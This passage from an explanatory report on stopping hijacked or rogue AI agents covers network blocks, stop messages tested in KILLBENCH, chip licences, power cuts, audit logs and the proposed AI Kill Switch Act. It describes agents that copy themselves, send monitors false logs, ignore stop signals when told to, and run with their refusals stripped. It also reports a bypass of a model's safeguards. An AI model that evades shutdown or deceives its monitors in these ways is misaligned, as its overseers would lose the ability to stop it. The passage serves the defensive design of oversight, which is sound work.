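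Cutting off a whole data centre is much harder, because it means reaching every company that carries its traffic, and one missed connection can be enough to keep the agent online. Suppose a data centre has four network links, each with a different provider. If each provider independently has a 90 per cent chance of acting within an hour, the chance that all four do so is only about 66 per cent. Cutting every link would also disconnect everyone else who uses the data centre.

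A network block also leaves the agent running. The agent can keep working on files on its own server, and it may resume its attack when the connection returns. The block is therefore a reasonable temporary measure, as long as somebody uses the time to find and stop the agent.

### Signals that ask the agent to stop

The owner of a website under attack might instead put a message on its pages telling the agent to stop, without needing to know who runs the agent or get anyone's permission. Lee, Kim and Park's *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* introduces KILLBENCH, a test of whether such messages work.

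The researchers gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful requests on test websites, such as collecting people's personal details or scanning a site for weaknesses. Each request used one of ten known tricks for getting a model to misbehave. The researchers then placed a message on the second page the agent visited. The tests used GPT-5.2, Grok-4.3, two models that anyone can download (Gemma4 and Qwen3.6), and a version of Qwen3.5 modified to remove its refusals.

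Some agents refused the request before they saw the message, so the team left those runs out of its main measure:

Stop rate = runs stopped at the message ÷ runs in which the agent hadn't already refused

For example, if an agent refused 40 of 100 requests unprompted and stopped at the message in 30 others, the stop rate would be 30 of the remaining 60, or 50 per cent. The team also gave 250 harmless tasks to agents running on GPT-5.2, to see whether the messages would stop those too.

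| Message on the page | Average stop rate for harmful requests | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 79% |
| Direct command to stop | 46% | 1% |
| Legal warning | 23% | 2% |
| Computer-optimised string of characters | 4% | 48% |
| AutoGuard, a message found by automated search | 47% | 22% |

AutoGuard tries to convince the model that its task is illegitimate, instead of simply ordering it to stop. At its best, it stopped 98 per cent of runs by a Grok-4.3 agent that could also read images. But results varied greatly between models. The average stop rate across all the messages was 46 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 9 per cent for Gemma4.

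An attacker can make the messages less effective. When the team told agents in advance to ignore any stop signal on a page, AutoGuard's stop rate fell to 16 per cent and the direct command's to 8 per cent. The legal warning almost never worked on the modified Qwen model, perhaps because the modification had removed the model's tendency to respect the law. The block therefore must not depend on the agent's cooperation.

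The harm to innocent agents is an even bigger problem. Suppose a million agents, 10 of them rogue, visit a site that displays AutoGuard's message, and each has one task. At KILLBENCH's average rates, the message would stop about five rogue agents and make about 567,000 harmless tasks fail. Lee and colleagues suggest showing such messages only where an agent could do serious damage, such as on payment pages or where users can export data in bulk. Fewer innocent agents would then see them, but legitimate purchasing agents still would, because they have to use payment pages.

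Stop rates on real websites would probably be lower, because the test made sure the agent saw the message. A real agent might never visit the right page, or its software might leave out the hidden text. The team also tested only messages on web pages and ran each combination once. GPT-5.2 is now several versions old, and newer models may respond differently.

### Closing the cloud account

If purchasing-07 runs on a rented server, the furniture maker or the cloud company can shut that server down, which stops both the agent's program and its access to the model. Some cloud companies also offer a narrower option. Microsoft's *Stop a session* describes a command that ends one session of an agent hosted on the company's service. Staff may also have to disable the agent itself to keep it from starting a new session.

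The cloud company's help is needed when the furniture maker can't block the agent itself, for instance because a hijacker has changed its administrator's password. But the cloud company may not know which of the furniture maker's programs is the agent, so it might have to suspend the whole account, including the website and payroll.

Under the earlier rule for weighing harms, suspending the account requires much stronger evidence than stopping only the agent. If suspension caused 40 times as much harm and both actions prevented the same harm, the threshold for suspension would also be 40 times as high.

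Closing the account doesn't affect copies of the agent on other companies' servers. It may also fail to stop the original if the agent has opened a second account with a stolen payment card. The cloud company can search for accounts with the same payment details or the same software, but only on its own service.

### Chips that need a licence

A data-centre operator can already disconnect a chip, but it needs to know which one. A popular model may run on thousands of chips, each serving many customers at once. The purchasing agent's next request could go to any of those chips, so disconnecting one would barely affect the agent, while disconnecting them all would be a full shutdown.

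In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposed giving an outside body control over advanced AI chips. Under its plan, as Axios describes it, a chip would work only with a valid "operating license". Without one, any AI system that relied on the chip would lose that computing power.

Suppose each chip needed a new digitally signed licence every 24 hours. The licensing body could stop a chip by refusing to renew its licence, and the chip would shut down when the old one expired, after 12 hours on average. That is nearly as long as OpenAI's agents needed to spread through Hugging Face's systems. Hourly licences would cut the average to 30 minutes, but as with heartbeat-bound credentials, a fault at the licensing body lasting more than an hour would stop every chip. The body could also send an immediate stop command, though an attacker who controlled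 the chip's network connection might be able to block it.

A licence is better suited to stopping an organisation than a single agent. If a company refused to stop a dangerous model, the licensing body could shut down the company's chips without entering its building. It couldn't use the licence to stop purchasing-07 alone, because the chip cannot separate that agent's calculations from the others it runs.

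The operating licence was still a proposal when Axios described it in September 2026. Versions of the technology exist, but CNAS says they would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. A chip is harder to protect than a distant server because its owner can spend months examining it in a laboratory. Countries with access to the most advanced chips would also have to agree to build the mechanism into all of them, and foreign buyers may not trust a chip that another government can switch off. Even then, the mechanism would not affect chips that people already own.

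### Cutting the power

Cutting the power could stop an AI system, because no computer runs without electricity. But in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a study from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) find that if an AI system escaped its operator's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state authorities in the US could lawfully cut its power quickly.

The study places a power cut last among six responses because it is the least precise and most costly. People would first try to detect the problem, then to revoke credentials or disconnect the system voluntarily. If that failed, the developer could shut down the model or the data-centre operator could shut down the facility. The authorities could then try to force network companies to disconnect the system before resorting to a power cut.

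The earlier responses might fail because the developer is unwilling or unable to act, because the AI system has turned the developer's tools against the developer, or because people can't agree in time that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues explain that a capable AI system could cause all four problems at once by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people in charge.

In one illustrative scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a closed model and adapts it for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs its agent on rented equipment in a colocation data centre, a building where many companies keep their computers. The model's developer has no control over the adapted agent or the equipment. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates more credentials for itself through the firm's billing account, so nobody has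 a full list of its access. It demands payments disguised as consulting fees and sends the firm false logs so that the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

A more useful test than the end of civilisation is an agent that is dangerous, but not overwhelmingly so, and runs on equipment somebody can identify. In an extreme emergency, officials might simply ignore the law. In this case, if the private companies didn't act voluntarily, the authorities would probably have to go to court. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) notes that the delay could give the agent time to copy itself elsewhere. American grid rules don't anticipate needing to disconnect an industrial site urgently because its computers are harming people thousands of miles away.

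The study identifies five ways a shutdown order could fail, including the difficulty of finding the agent, the data centre's backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. The agent may be hard to find because running a model takes far less computing power than training one. The sites that could host a rogue agent are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than those where developers train their models.

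Backup power is the clearest practical obstacle to cutting off a data centre's electricity. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on their own supply. American officials already rely on this ability. In July 2026, the US Energy Department told East Coast data centres to use their backup generators during a heatwave to leave more grid power for residents' air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

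Suppose a data centre's generators have enough fuel for 48 hours. If the utility cuts the grid connection, the agent could keep running for that long, or longer if more fuel is delivered. To stop it sooner, the data-centre operator, who controls the generators and batteries, would have to switch them off too. But an operator willing to do that could probably unplug only the equipment rented by the firm running the agent, and leave a hospital's computers in the next room running.

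A power cut is therefore most useful in the few cases where the operator refuses to cooperate, the authorities have found the right building and the agent can't move elsewhere in time. Colgan and colleagues say their analysis doesn't apply to agents that can re-establish themselves faster than people can detect them and issue an order. They also criticise current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

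### When a rogue AI has spread around the world

If copies of an AI system were running in many countries, no single building or company would be the right target. In a 2025 paper, Vermeer, a researcher at RAND, considered how governments could respond to such a system. One option is to disrupt the internet on a very large scale, which could make it harder for the copies to spread and coordinate but would also severely disrupt essential services. It probably wouldn't work completely, because the internet has many alternative routes and no single centre.

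Another option is to release specialised AI programs against the rogue system. Vermeer discusses "digital vermin" and "hunter/killer AI", which could be more precise than shutting down the internet. But these programs remain speculative, they might not defeat a sophisticated rogue system, and people could also lose control of them. Kurishita's response network would carry a milder version of the risk of losing control, since it would place AI agents inside many organisations to look for rogue ones.

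Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution, particularly because they would work only under demanding assumptions. This assessment is preliminary and concerns an extreme case, but it suggests that governments shouldn't count on a global shutdown if narrower measures fail. It has little bearing on purchasing-07, which the furniture maker can stop in several ways tonight.

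### Copies of openly released models

A rogue agent can be hard to stop even before it spreads around the world. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and they can't switch off the downloaded copies. One example is the modified Qwen model in KILLBENCH. Somebody removed its refusals and posted it on Hugging Face, where it was the most popular version of its kind. It never refused a harmful request unprompted.

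That model has about 35 billion parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. At four bits each, a common level of compression, they take up about 17.5 gigabytes, which fits on a good home computer. Somebody could copy the file over a connection of one gigabit per second in less than two and a half minutes, probably before the response network's authorisers had finished reading the evidence.

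Suppose an agent running on such a copy attacks the timber supplier. If the response network can find the person running the agent, it can try to obtain an order against them. If the agent runs on a rented server, the order can go to the cloud company. Hugging Face could also remove the model from its website, but that would only prevent new downloads from there. An order to the original developer would achieve nothing, because the developer has no connection to the copy.

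Sometimes there may be nobody to give the order to. The agent's owner might have abandoned it, or the agent might have copied itself to computers whose owners don't know it is there. Blycha and colleagues cite research published by Anthropic in October 2026 suggesting that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. Shutting down data centres would not stop those copies.

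The network could still warn suppliers about the attack. The suppliers could then lock the affected accounts, reset stolen passwords and block the agent's addresses. They could also try a message like AutoGuard's, which doesn't need an owner's cooperation. In KILLBENCH, it stopped the modified Qwen model in 39 per cent of runs.

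## Recording, reviewing and lifting an order

Suppose the furniture maker has suspended purchasing-07 and the password guessing has stopped. Somebody still has to find out whether the block was right and decide when the agent can restart. Existing rules give little guidance. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully explains what people must preserve or when the system may restart.

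### What to write down

The record should start before the order is issued and include the name of whoever requested it, the result of the second check, and the evidence in its original form, such as the supplier's login records. It should also include what each authoriser saw on screen, because Bybit's signers approved a different transaction from the one they were shown.

Once the network sends the order, the record should contain the exact signed text, the time the furniture maker received it, what the company did, and when each control point confirmed the block. It should also include side effects, which come later and are easy to forget, such as the timber arriving four days late or the freight agent stopping too.

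Staff should save the evidence when they make the decision, because assembling it afterwards is unreliable. The FBI is supposed to keep a file supporting the factual statements in each application to the court that authorises intelligence surveillance. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *DOJ OIG Releases Audit Report on the FBI’s Execution of its Woods* describes an audit of 29 applications. The Justice Department reported 209 errors in them to the court and judged four material. In over 200 other instances, the file lacked adequate support, which officials later found elsewhere. Files were wholly or partly missing for 183 of more than 7,000 applications.

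### How a tamper-evident log works

A record has limited use if the response network can quietly change it after a complaint. A tamper-evident log uses hashes to expose such changes. A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from data. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing one character of the data gives a completely different hash, and there is no practical way to find other data with the same hash.

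In the simplest kind of log, each entry includes the hash of the one before. If *h*ₙ is the hash of entry *n*, then:

*h*ₙ = hash(contents of entry *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Suppose entry 1 records the alert, entry 2 records authoriser 2's approval and entry 3 records authoriser 5's. Authoriser 2 approved the order at 23:30, after it had gone out, but somebody later changes the recorded time to 22:51. This changes the hash of entry 2, which no longer matches the copy stored in entry 3.

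The forger can recalculate entry 3 and everything after it, which makes the log consistent again but changes its latest hash. Outsiders therefore need their own copies of that hash. The network could include it in the short signed message it sends to member companies every minute. A rewritten log would then conflict with every member's copy, unless the forger changed only entries from the last minute.

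The web has a working system of this kind, called Certificate Transparency. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that the attack led to public logs where website owners can look for certificates they never asked for. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with proof that at least two logs have received it.

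Checking a simple chain means downloading every entry, which would be slow for a log of the whole web. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* specifies a tree instead. The log hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single top hash covers every entry.

Suppose a log has seven entries and the furniture maker wants proof that entry 4 is among them. The log supplies three hashes: one of entry 3, one covering entries 1 and 2, and one covering entries 5 to 7. The company hashes entry 4, then combines the result with each of the three in that order. If the final result equals the top hash, entry 4 is in the log. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes.

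A similar check shows whether anyone has changed earlier entries. Suppose the company saved the top hash when the log had four entries. The log now supplies one hash covering the three new entries. Combining that hash with the saved one should give the new top hash. If anyone has changed any of the first four entries, the result won't match.

### What a log can't show

A log helps people catch a bad certificate or order only if somebody checks it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, an address belonging to the internet company Cloudflare. All twelve were in public logs. Cloudflare runs such logs and alerts its customers to suspicious certificates, but it learned of these only in September 2025, when outsiders reported them. Its monitoring didn't cover certificates for numerical addresses. It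 had also left alerts off for some of its domains because there were too many alerts to read. Fina said the certificates were for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse.

Customers had the same trouble with alerts. Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* quotes one who turned the alerts off after being flooded with notices of routine certificate renewals. A response network should therefore alert the furniture maker only to entries about its own agents.

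A dishonest log operator can also show different versions of the log to different people. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and leave the remedy outside their standard. Members of a response network could regularly compare the latest hashes they had received, which would expose the deception unless they had all received the same false version.

If nobody logs an order, every hash still matches, so checking the hashes won't reveal the omission. The furniture maker could refuse orders that arrive without a signed receipt from the log, much as browsers reject website certificates that lack one. But a fault in the log would then keep genuine orders from taking effect. A reasonable compromise is to accept a short automatic hold without a receipt and require one for anything longer.

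Hashes cannot detect that evidence was false when it was recorded. If the timber supplier invented the 6,200 failed logins, the log proves only that nobody has changed the figure since Saturday night. A reviewer needs evidence from another source, such as the furniture maker's own network records.

### One order from start to finish

The table follows the block on purchasing-07 on the assumption that somebody really had hijacked it.

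| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Saturday 22:40 (minute 0) | Two automatic checks agree, and a 30-minute hold begins |
| 22:54 (minute 14) | A second authoriser approves order 118, which extends the block to 04:40 |
| 22:57 | The furniture maker confirms that the agent has stopped |
| 23:10 | The network sends the company its reasons, the evidence and instructions for appealing |
| Sunday 04:00 | Four authorisers read the company's reply and extend the block to the following Saturday |
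| Wednesday | A reviewer who took no part in the decision upholds it |
| Thursday | The agent restarts with new credentials and can only read prices |
| Friday | The agent can place orders of up to $1,000 if a person approves each one |
| Saturday 22:40 | The block expires, and the company can restore the agent's full spending limit |

The reasons for an order have to be detailed enough for the company to answer them. If the only reason given is "suspicious activity", the company has nothing specific to dispute. If it knows the supplier's name and the times of the logins, it can check whether its own staff were running a test that the supplier had agreed to.

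The reviewer should examine orders that have ended as well as those still running. A six-hour block ends long before Wednesday's review, so if the network reviewed only blocks still in force, nobody would check the short ones, which need the fewest approvals.

When an order expires, the ban ends, but nobody has to restart the agent. If the network stops communicating, an innocent company can resume work without asking permission. A company that knows its agent is still compromised should leave it off, and should take responsibility for any harm that results from restarting it.

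Gruetzemacher warns that relaxing containment before dealing with the threat puts everyone back where they started. Before restarting purchasing-07, the furniture maker has to find the invoice with the hidden instructions, remove those instructions from the agent's memory and replace every password the agent held.

Anthropic's models returned in stages after the US government's June 2026 directive. The government had cited a way to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block that method before restoring access worldwide. Perez observes that current rules on stopping AI contain almost nothing on this kind of conditional reopening.

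### Preserving the agent

Deleting a rogue agent out of fear would destroy the best evidence of whether a person had hijacked it, which other suppliers it had attacked and whether it had copied itself. It might also destroy the furniture maker's proof that the agent was harmless. After the Hugging Face attack, METR could correct the first theory about the agents' motive because their messages and reasoning had survived.

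The company should save the agent's instructions, memory, files and list of scheduled jobs, and record which model version it used. It should also copy the server's working memory, which is lost when the power goes off. The safest sequence is to suspend the agent's credentials, disconnect the server from the network, make the copy and only then switch the server off. The company should record the copy's hash in the log so that a reviewer can check later that nobody has altered the copy. If the agent is doing serious damage and only cutting the power will stop it, the company should cut the power, even though the contents of working memory will be lost.

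People can contain a rogue agent without deleting its files. Gruetzemacher accepts that a contained system may survive for a while, as long as people remove its ability to operate freely before recovery begins. Kurishita's plan to steer rogue agents into quarantine would also keep them available for analysis.

A saved copy of an agent is still a hazard, because somebody could restart it, and its files may contain suppliers' confidential prices. The company should encrypt the copy, keep it offline and require two people to open it. It can delete the copy on a fixed date unless an appeal or investigation is still running.

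### Acting first under US surveillance law

American law has long allowed officials, in some cases, to act first and seek approval afterwards. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 generally requires investigators to get an order from a special court before conducting electronic surveillance for foreign intelligence in the United States. In an emergency, the attorney general can let them start without an order.

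*Title 50* of the U.S. Code lets the attorney general authorize emergency surveillance before getting a court order if the attorney general reasonably concludes that there is no time to get an order and that the facts would justify one. The attorney general must tell a judge at the time of the decision and apply for an order within seven days. Without the court's approval, the surveillance must stop when investigators have the information they wanted, the judge refuses the application, or seven days have passed, whichever comes first.

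If the judge refuses, the government can't use the results in court or other official proceedings. It also can't use information about Americans in any other way without their consent, unless the information points to a threat of death or serious injury and the attorney general approves. Officials who act on weak evidence risk losing whatever they find. A block has no equivalent penalty, because a judge can't undo the harm it has already caused, such as a factory's lost week of production. Reviews of block orders should therefore come sooner than FISA's seven days where possible, and the network should compensate those harmed by its mistakes.

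The use of an emergency power can rise quickly. In March 2003, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Expands Clandestine Surveillance Operations*, Attorney General John Ashcroft said he had authorised more than 170 emergency searches since the attacks of September 11, 2001. His predecessors had authorised 47 in the previous 20 years, so the yearly rate had risen about fiftyfold. The deadline for applying to the court was then 72 hours, less than half what it is now. The attacks may well have justified the increase, but a response network should expect a similar surge after a frightening incident and have reviewers ready for it.

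The FBI did much worse with a related practice outside FISA. *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* (2010) describes at least 722 "exigent letters" that one FBI unit sent to phone companies between 2003 and 2006. The unit asked for records on more than 2,000 phone numbers, claiming urgent circumstances, and in most of the letters it said that subpoenas were on the way. In many cases there was no emergency, and in most cases nobody had requested a subpoena. The FBI later issued 11 blanket demands to cover records it already had, although the law didn't allow retroactive approval.

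FBI staff told the inspectors that they thought somebody else had approved the exigent letters, or that the phone companies accepted them. The companies had employees working in the FBI unit's office, and some of those employees wrote the letters for FBI staff to sign. A response network that works closely with a few cloud companies could develop the same habits. The best protection is for the cloud company's software to end a block automatically when the required approval doesn't arrive. Exigent letters had no such limit, and the FBI kept the records whether or not a subpoena followed.

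Inspections eventually helped, but the exigent letters had continued for more than three years before the inspector general exposed them. After the inspector general's first report in March 2007, the FBI stopped sending the letters, trained its staff and purged records connected with nearly 20 per cent of the numbers in the letters and blanket demands. Klein (2026), in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, describes a similar improvement under Section 702, a separate FISA power to target foreigners abroad. The inspector general found that improper FBI searches of Section 702 data had fallen substantially since Congress tightened the rules in 2024.

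### Appeals and compensation

A FISA judge hears only the government's side, because a target who knew about the surveillance could evade it. The furniture maker already knows that its agent has stopped, so the network has little reason to exclude the company from the review. The company should be able to argue that the network blocked the wrong agent, that the agent is harmless, that the block is too broad or that the network lacks the power to impose it.

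Obvious mistakes need a quick answer by phone, at any hour. But letting any one authoriser lift a block would be risky, because in the earlier example there was a 30 per cent chance that at least one of the seven was corrupted. Requiring two to agree reduces the risk to 4.4 per cent. Harder disputes can go to the independent reviewer and then to a court. The haulage firm should also be able to appeal if the block stops its freight agent, and the timber supplier should have a chance to object before the network lets purchasing-07 back online.

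If the agent turns out to be harmless, the network should compensate the company, even if the order looked reasonable at the time, because the company bore a loss to protect everyone else. The network could pay less if the company caused the suspicion, for instance by testing passwords without telling the supplier.

Compensation would also give the network a reason to improve its evidence. In the earlier example, two independent checks led it to block about 10 rogue agents and one harmless one. If it owed $2 million for each harmless agent it blocked, it would pay $2 million while preventing $490 million of harm. If the second check wrongly confirmed a quarter of the first one's false alarms, the network would block about 250 harmless agents and owe $500 million, more than the harm it prevented. The money should come from the network's budget, because authorisers who might have to pay personally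 would be afraid to approve orders.

Companies that carry out an order also need protection. FISA requires the government to pay phone companies and others the going rate for their help, and bars lawsuits against them for helping under a court order or an emergency request. A cloud company that obeys a valid block order should have similar protection from lawsuits by its customer, who could bring a claim against the network instead.

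### Secret orders and drills

Publishing an order immediately could warn a hijacker or reveal a flaw that other attackers could use. The network can instead put the order's hash in the public log immediately and publish the text later, so that anyone can then check the text against the hash. It should add a long random string to the text before hashing it, so that nobody can work out the order early by hashing likely wordings and looking for a match.

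Secrecy needs a default time limit, perhaps 90 days, which only the independent reviewer can extend. The network can publish totals in the meantime. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* gives the number of applications that the secret court granted, modified or denied, but not the applications themselves.

Real orders may be too rare to show whether the system works, so the network also needs regular drills. It could place a harmless dummy agent at the furniture maker and order it blocked late on a Saturday, without warning. The drill should continue until staff have restored the agent, because a company that can stop an agent but not restart it will hesitate to obey a real order. Drill orders need their own signing keys, so that nobody can reuse a drill approval in a real order.

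A run of successful drills does not rule out a substantial failure rate. Even if each drill had a 14 per cent chance of failing, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of completing 20 drills without a failure.

### What an auditor could measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to block | From the first alert to the agent's last observed action | An average hides a few very slow cases |
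| Share of orders later reversed | Orders that reviewers found wrong, divided by all orders reviewed | Lenient reviewers make the network look accurate |
| Time to restore | From the decision to lift the block to the agent's return to normal work | The company may have caused some of the delay |
| Orders extended past expiry | Count extensions with new approvals separately from blocks that simply continued | The network can let an order end and issue a new one against the same agent |

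A block that continues past its expiry date without approval is always a failure, so there should be none. It is harder to judge what share of blocks reviewers should reverse. With two independent checks, about 9 per cent of blocks would stop harmless agents. If reviewers upheld 50 blocks in a row, there would be less than a 1 per cent chance that all 50 agents were rogue, so the auditor should ask how closely the reviewers had looked. Automatic holds should be counted separately, because holds that do little enough harm to be justified at a 0.8 per cent chance of danger could be wrong more than nine times in ten without breaking the rule.

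A court's approval rate can depend heavily on which applications are counted. The Department of Justice (2026) reports that in 2025 the FISA court approved surveillance in all 250 final applications that requested electronic surveillance. The same report includes the courts' own figures, which count applications as officials first proposed them and include physical searches. By that count, the court modified or denied, at least in part, 100 of 257. The first figure makes the court look like a rubber stamp, while the second suggests that it often demands changes before officials file the final version. Neither figure separates emergencies from ordinary cases, though the U.S. Code requires reports to Congress to count emergency surveillances and the later orders approving or denying them.

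### Whether review slows an emergency

Most of this checking happens after the agent has stopped, so it doesn't use up the minutes that people who run emergency systems may worry about losing. In the timeline, the hold begins at minute 0, before anyone has approved anything, and the independent review begins days later. Software can add a log entry in a fraction of a second.

Review could still slow decisions by making authorisers cautious. An authoriser who expects criticism may ask for one more check before approving order 118. The hold gives them a little time for that, and reviewers can reduce the fear of criticism by judging the decision on what the authoriser knew that night. Some caution is useful, since the FBI staff who sent exigent letters faced no review and used them when nothing was urgent.

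The staff time needed is a more serious problem. If each review takes two working days, reviewing the 11 agents that fail both checks would take 22 days, but reviewing all 1,010 first alerts would keep about nine people busy for a year. The network could review every confirmed block and a random sample of the automatic holds, as long as its own staff don't choose the sample.

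## Legal powers to order an AI system stopped

A response network can set rules for companies that join it, but only a law can force a company that hasn't joined to obey a block order. Congress has not passed such a law for AI systems. Perez finds that American state laws on AI impose duties to report, assess or disclose, but don't give anyone the power to interrupt a system. President Trump's June 2026 executive order on advanced AI doesn't name anyone who may order a halt.

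Lawmakers can require a company to keep a working kill switch, or they can let an official order the company to use it. An order achieves little if the company has no working switch, and a law that only requires a switch doesn't force a company to use it when the company wants to keep its agent running. Most of the texts below do one or the other.

### How export controls stopped two models

The US government has already used a law written for another purpose to restrict access to AI models. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to Perez, it was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use. Fable came with additional classifiers that passed requests about cyber-security, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department sent the letter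 that barred foreign nationals from both models and led Anthropic to withdraw them from everyone.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out two conflicting accounts of the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after it refused. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow bypass that exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models had the same weakness. The government disclosed no specific national-security finding that would let outsiders judge between the two accounts.

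Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, although Perez describes it as unpublished. The letter was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it now needs a licence to export something. The government can send such a letter without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein says it had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

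The letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by people from listed countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But its ban covered nationals of every foreign country, and it didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

The hardest legal question is whether a model's answer to a customer counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Giving the model's weights (its parameters) to a foreign engineer at Anthropic would probably qualify, but an ordinary customer never receives them. The Harvard Law Review compares customers' use of the model to cloud computing, which the Commerce Department has treated as a service outside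 the export rules.

Commerce could reply that a customer can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review considers this a stretch, because the deemed-export rule already exempts the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests a better argument, that particular answers, such as help with cyber-attack software, might count as controlled technology. That would support a ban on those answers better than a ban on all foreign users. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted that existing law covered it.

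The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23. Such cases are difficult because the Export Control Reform Act exempts these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which people usually challenge federal agencies. The government lifted the ban about a week later, having already loosened the restrictions on Mythos. Fable returned worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the letter, once Anthropic had a classifier that blocked the bypass. CEPA, a think tank that studies relations between Europe and America, argues that the ban hurt the cyber-defenders it was meant to help.

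The order worked within hours because Anthropic kept both models on servers it controlled and chose to comply. But the export rules did not specify how dangerous a model had to be to justify an order, or require officials to try a narrower measure first. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only under a transparent process set out in statute.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

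Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on July 23 to create such a process. In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats have since elected chair of their caucus, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in January.

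The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would let the secretary of homeland security issue orders through the director of CISA, the agency that told federal offices to disconnect SolarWinds software in 2020. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but wouldn't need their agreement, so the quorum, in the sense used earlier, would be one person.

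Only large companies would have to obey. A company would be covered if it offers others an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at American cloud prices, and if it earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security could change these definitions by rule each year.

In the draft that Lieu's office published, dated ten days before the bill's introduction, any of four events would allow an order:

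- the AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario"

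The figures of ten deaths and $100 million, which news reports often mention, apply only to the second event. The others require no harm. If the furniture maker asks its agent for solid oak and the agent orders oak-effect board to save money, the agent has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended. The definition alone would not prevent Homeland Security from acting, but an order would still have to be "proportionate", so the department couldn't sensibly shut down a model over a few boards.

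The secretary must also determine that an incident "has occurred". Strong evidence that an agent is about to cause a disaster would not be enough unless the agent had already done something on the list. The rule for weighing harms described earlier would allow an order on that evidence, because it depends on the probability of future harm.

### One account or the whole model

Homeland Security could order a company to stop running a model, cut off users' access to it or shut it down altogether. It could also order the company to suspend one "account, user, or use pattern", which is the closest any of the American proposals comes to a block order.

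If purchasing-07 started attacking suppliers, the order would go to the developer of the model it uses, since the furniture maker is far too small to qualify. The developer could suspend the furniture maker's account, which would stop all ten agents if they share it. Suspending a "use pattern" might be narrower, if the developer could tell purchasing-07's requests from the other agents' requests. Either way, the agent's passwords would still work, and the furniture maker could connect it to a different model. The bill would not let Homeland Security order the furniture maker itself to do anything.

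After receiving an order, the developer would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Homeland Security would then have to verify compliance, for example by audit or inspection, and report to Congress. The draft covers verification better than many kill-switch designs do.

The rules for ending an order are much weaker. An order has no expiry date and nobody has to renew it, so it could last indefinitely if nobody challenges it. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request fails if the secretary doesn't answer within five days. A company could therefore obey a mistaken order for a week before learning that the secretary still agreed with it. The company also has 60 days from receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review it.

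### When a fine costs less than obeying

A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. Other violations could cost up to $2 million a day.

A developer that just qualifies, with $500 million a year in revenue from the model, would lose about $1.4 million a day in sales during a full shutdown. The maximum fine would be nearly 15 times that loss. A developer that earned $30 billion a year from its model would lose about $82 million a day, roughly four times the fine. The daily loss equals the fine at about $7.3 billion in annual revenue. Above that, a company that cared only about money might prefer to pay the fine.

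The weakness of the fine matters less for narrow orders, because suspending one account costs a large developer almost nothing. Homeland Security could also ask the attorney general to take a defiant company to court. But the fine is weakest for a full shutdown of a very popular model, which is when the government would most need it.

### The sponsors' case and the critics

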